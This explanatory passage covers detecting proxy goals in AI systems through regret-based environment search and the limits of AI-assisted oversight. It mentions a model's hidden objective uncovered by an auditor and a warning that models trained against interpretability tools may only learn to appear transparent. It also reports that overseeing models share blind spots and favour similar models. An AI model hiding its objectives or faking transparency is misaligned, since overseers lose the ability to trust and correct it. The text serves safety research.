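They tested this on three simple games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied the share of telling levels, in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10% of the levels that training drew on. With ordinary training on random levels, the agents needed about 10% telling levels to learn the right goal in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game.

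The regret-based methods usually needed fewer telling levels. One kept a stock of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on those. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also made small random edits to them. In the corner game, agents trained with either method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were telling. When ACCEL was given the exact regret for each level, it did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was telling. Random testing would be very unlikely to find such a level in a few hundred tries.

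Exact regret is rarely available, however, because calculating it requires knowing the best possible result. The usual estimate compares the agent's current score on a level with its highest past score there. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimate will be too low. In the keys game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) develops better estimates, but notes that exact regret remains intractable for many complex tasks.

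The search also has to be able to reach the telling levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one, so it depended on finding some in the training levels. With edits that could, ACCEL learned the right goal even when it started without any telling levels. The same limit applies to a proxy that nobody has named. A level generator might separate the proxy from the intended goal by accident, since it can vary a combination of shapes that nobody has thought of as a feature, but only if it can build levels where the proxy and the goal differ.

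Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect this kind of search to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a stronger system should be better at inventing situations that expose another system's failures. If stronger models do have stranger proxies, this improvement could offset some of the added difficulty of catching them.

### Regret in language models

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied a regret-based search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. One model alternates between designer and agent. The designer writes a task as a working program, together with a hint, and the agent tries the task with and without the hint. The difference in the agent's reward serves as an estimate of regret, and training rewards the designer for making it large. At the largest size, the method's average score across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning was 5.3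 points higher than that of the best method with fixed tasks.

SPADE is meant to make models more capable, and it might not work well for finding proxies. Suppose a model pursues the end wall and ignores the coin. If a hint about the coin changes its behaviour, the estimated regret will be high and the search will favour that level. If the model still ignores the coin, its scores with and without the hint will both be low, so the estimated regret will be close to zero. The designer also writes the reward rules, so if it misunderstands a goal, that mistake could end up in the task. No published study seems to have used regret to look for proxy goals in a language model.

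### Judging what the search finds

Both kinds of search find concrete cases where an unnamed proxy leads to the wrong behaviour, but someone still has to know what the right behaviour is. This is easy when the case is an image of a cow in the desert. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward still indicates the right behaviour in unusual levels, but they point out that in practice it may be wrong in exactly those cases.

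Judging a model is harder when it knows more than the person overseeing it. A chess player who had never studied AlphaZero's games might mistake its bishop manoeuvre for a blunder. Judges may also disagree even when they have written rules. When Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether answers followed OpenAI's rules, each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers.

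Hubinger thought that giving the overseer AI assistants might prevent the fall in Olah's curve. The assistants could look through far more features and test cases than a person could, and explain the few that matter. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* also describes model diffing, which compares models to find how their concepts differ. An overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training without understanding each version from scratch.

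This reply is plausible, and the AI auditor that uncovered a hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5 gives it modest support, although people had written that objective in English. Hubinger also warns that if developers train a model to look good to an interpretability tool, it may learn only to look transparent.

Help from AI doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. In debate, one proposal, AI systems argue opposing sides and a person decides which is right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a fluent but wrong argument may persuade the person. A reward model can also check each step of another model's reasoning, but the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

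A more basic objection is that the assistant may have the same blind spots as the model it is checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often be right together just by chance, so the measure has to correct for this. In its simplest form, it counts how often both models are right or both are wrong. By chance, this would happen

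0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of the time. If it actually happened 91% of the time, the models would have covered half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they chose the same wrong answer. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

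Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of extra checks. Suppose each of two assistants misses 10% of proxies. If their misses are independent, together they will miss only 1%. If they miss the same proxies, they will still miss 10%.

Similarity between the assistant and the model can also help, because an assistant that encodes the same unnamed feature may detect when that feature is affecting the model's behaviour. But it may also have learned to treat the feature as a sign of good behaviour. An assistant trained differently is less likely to make that mistake, though it may also be less able to detect the feature.
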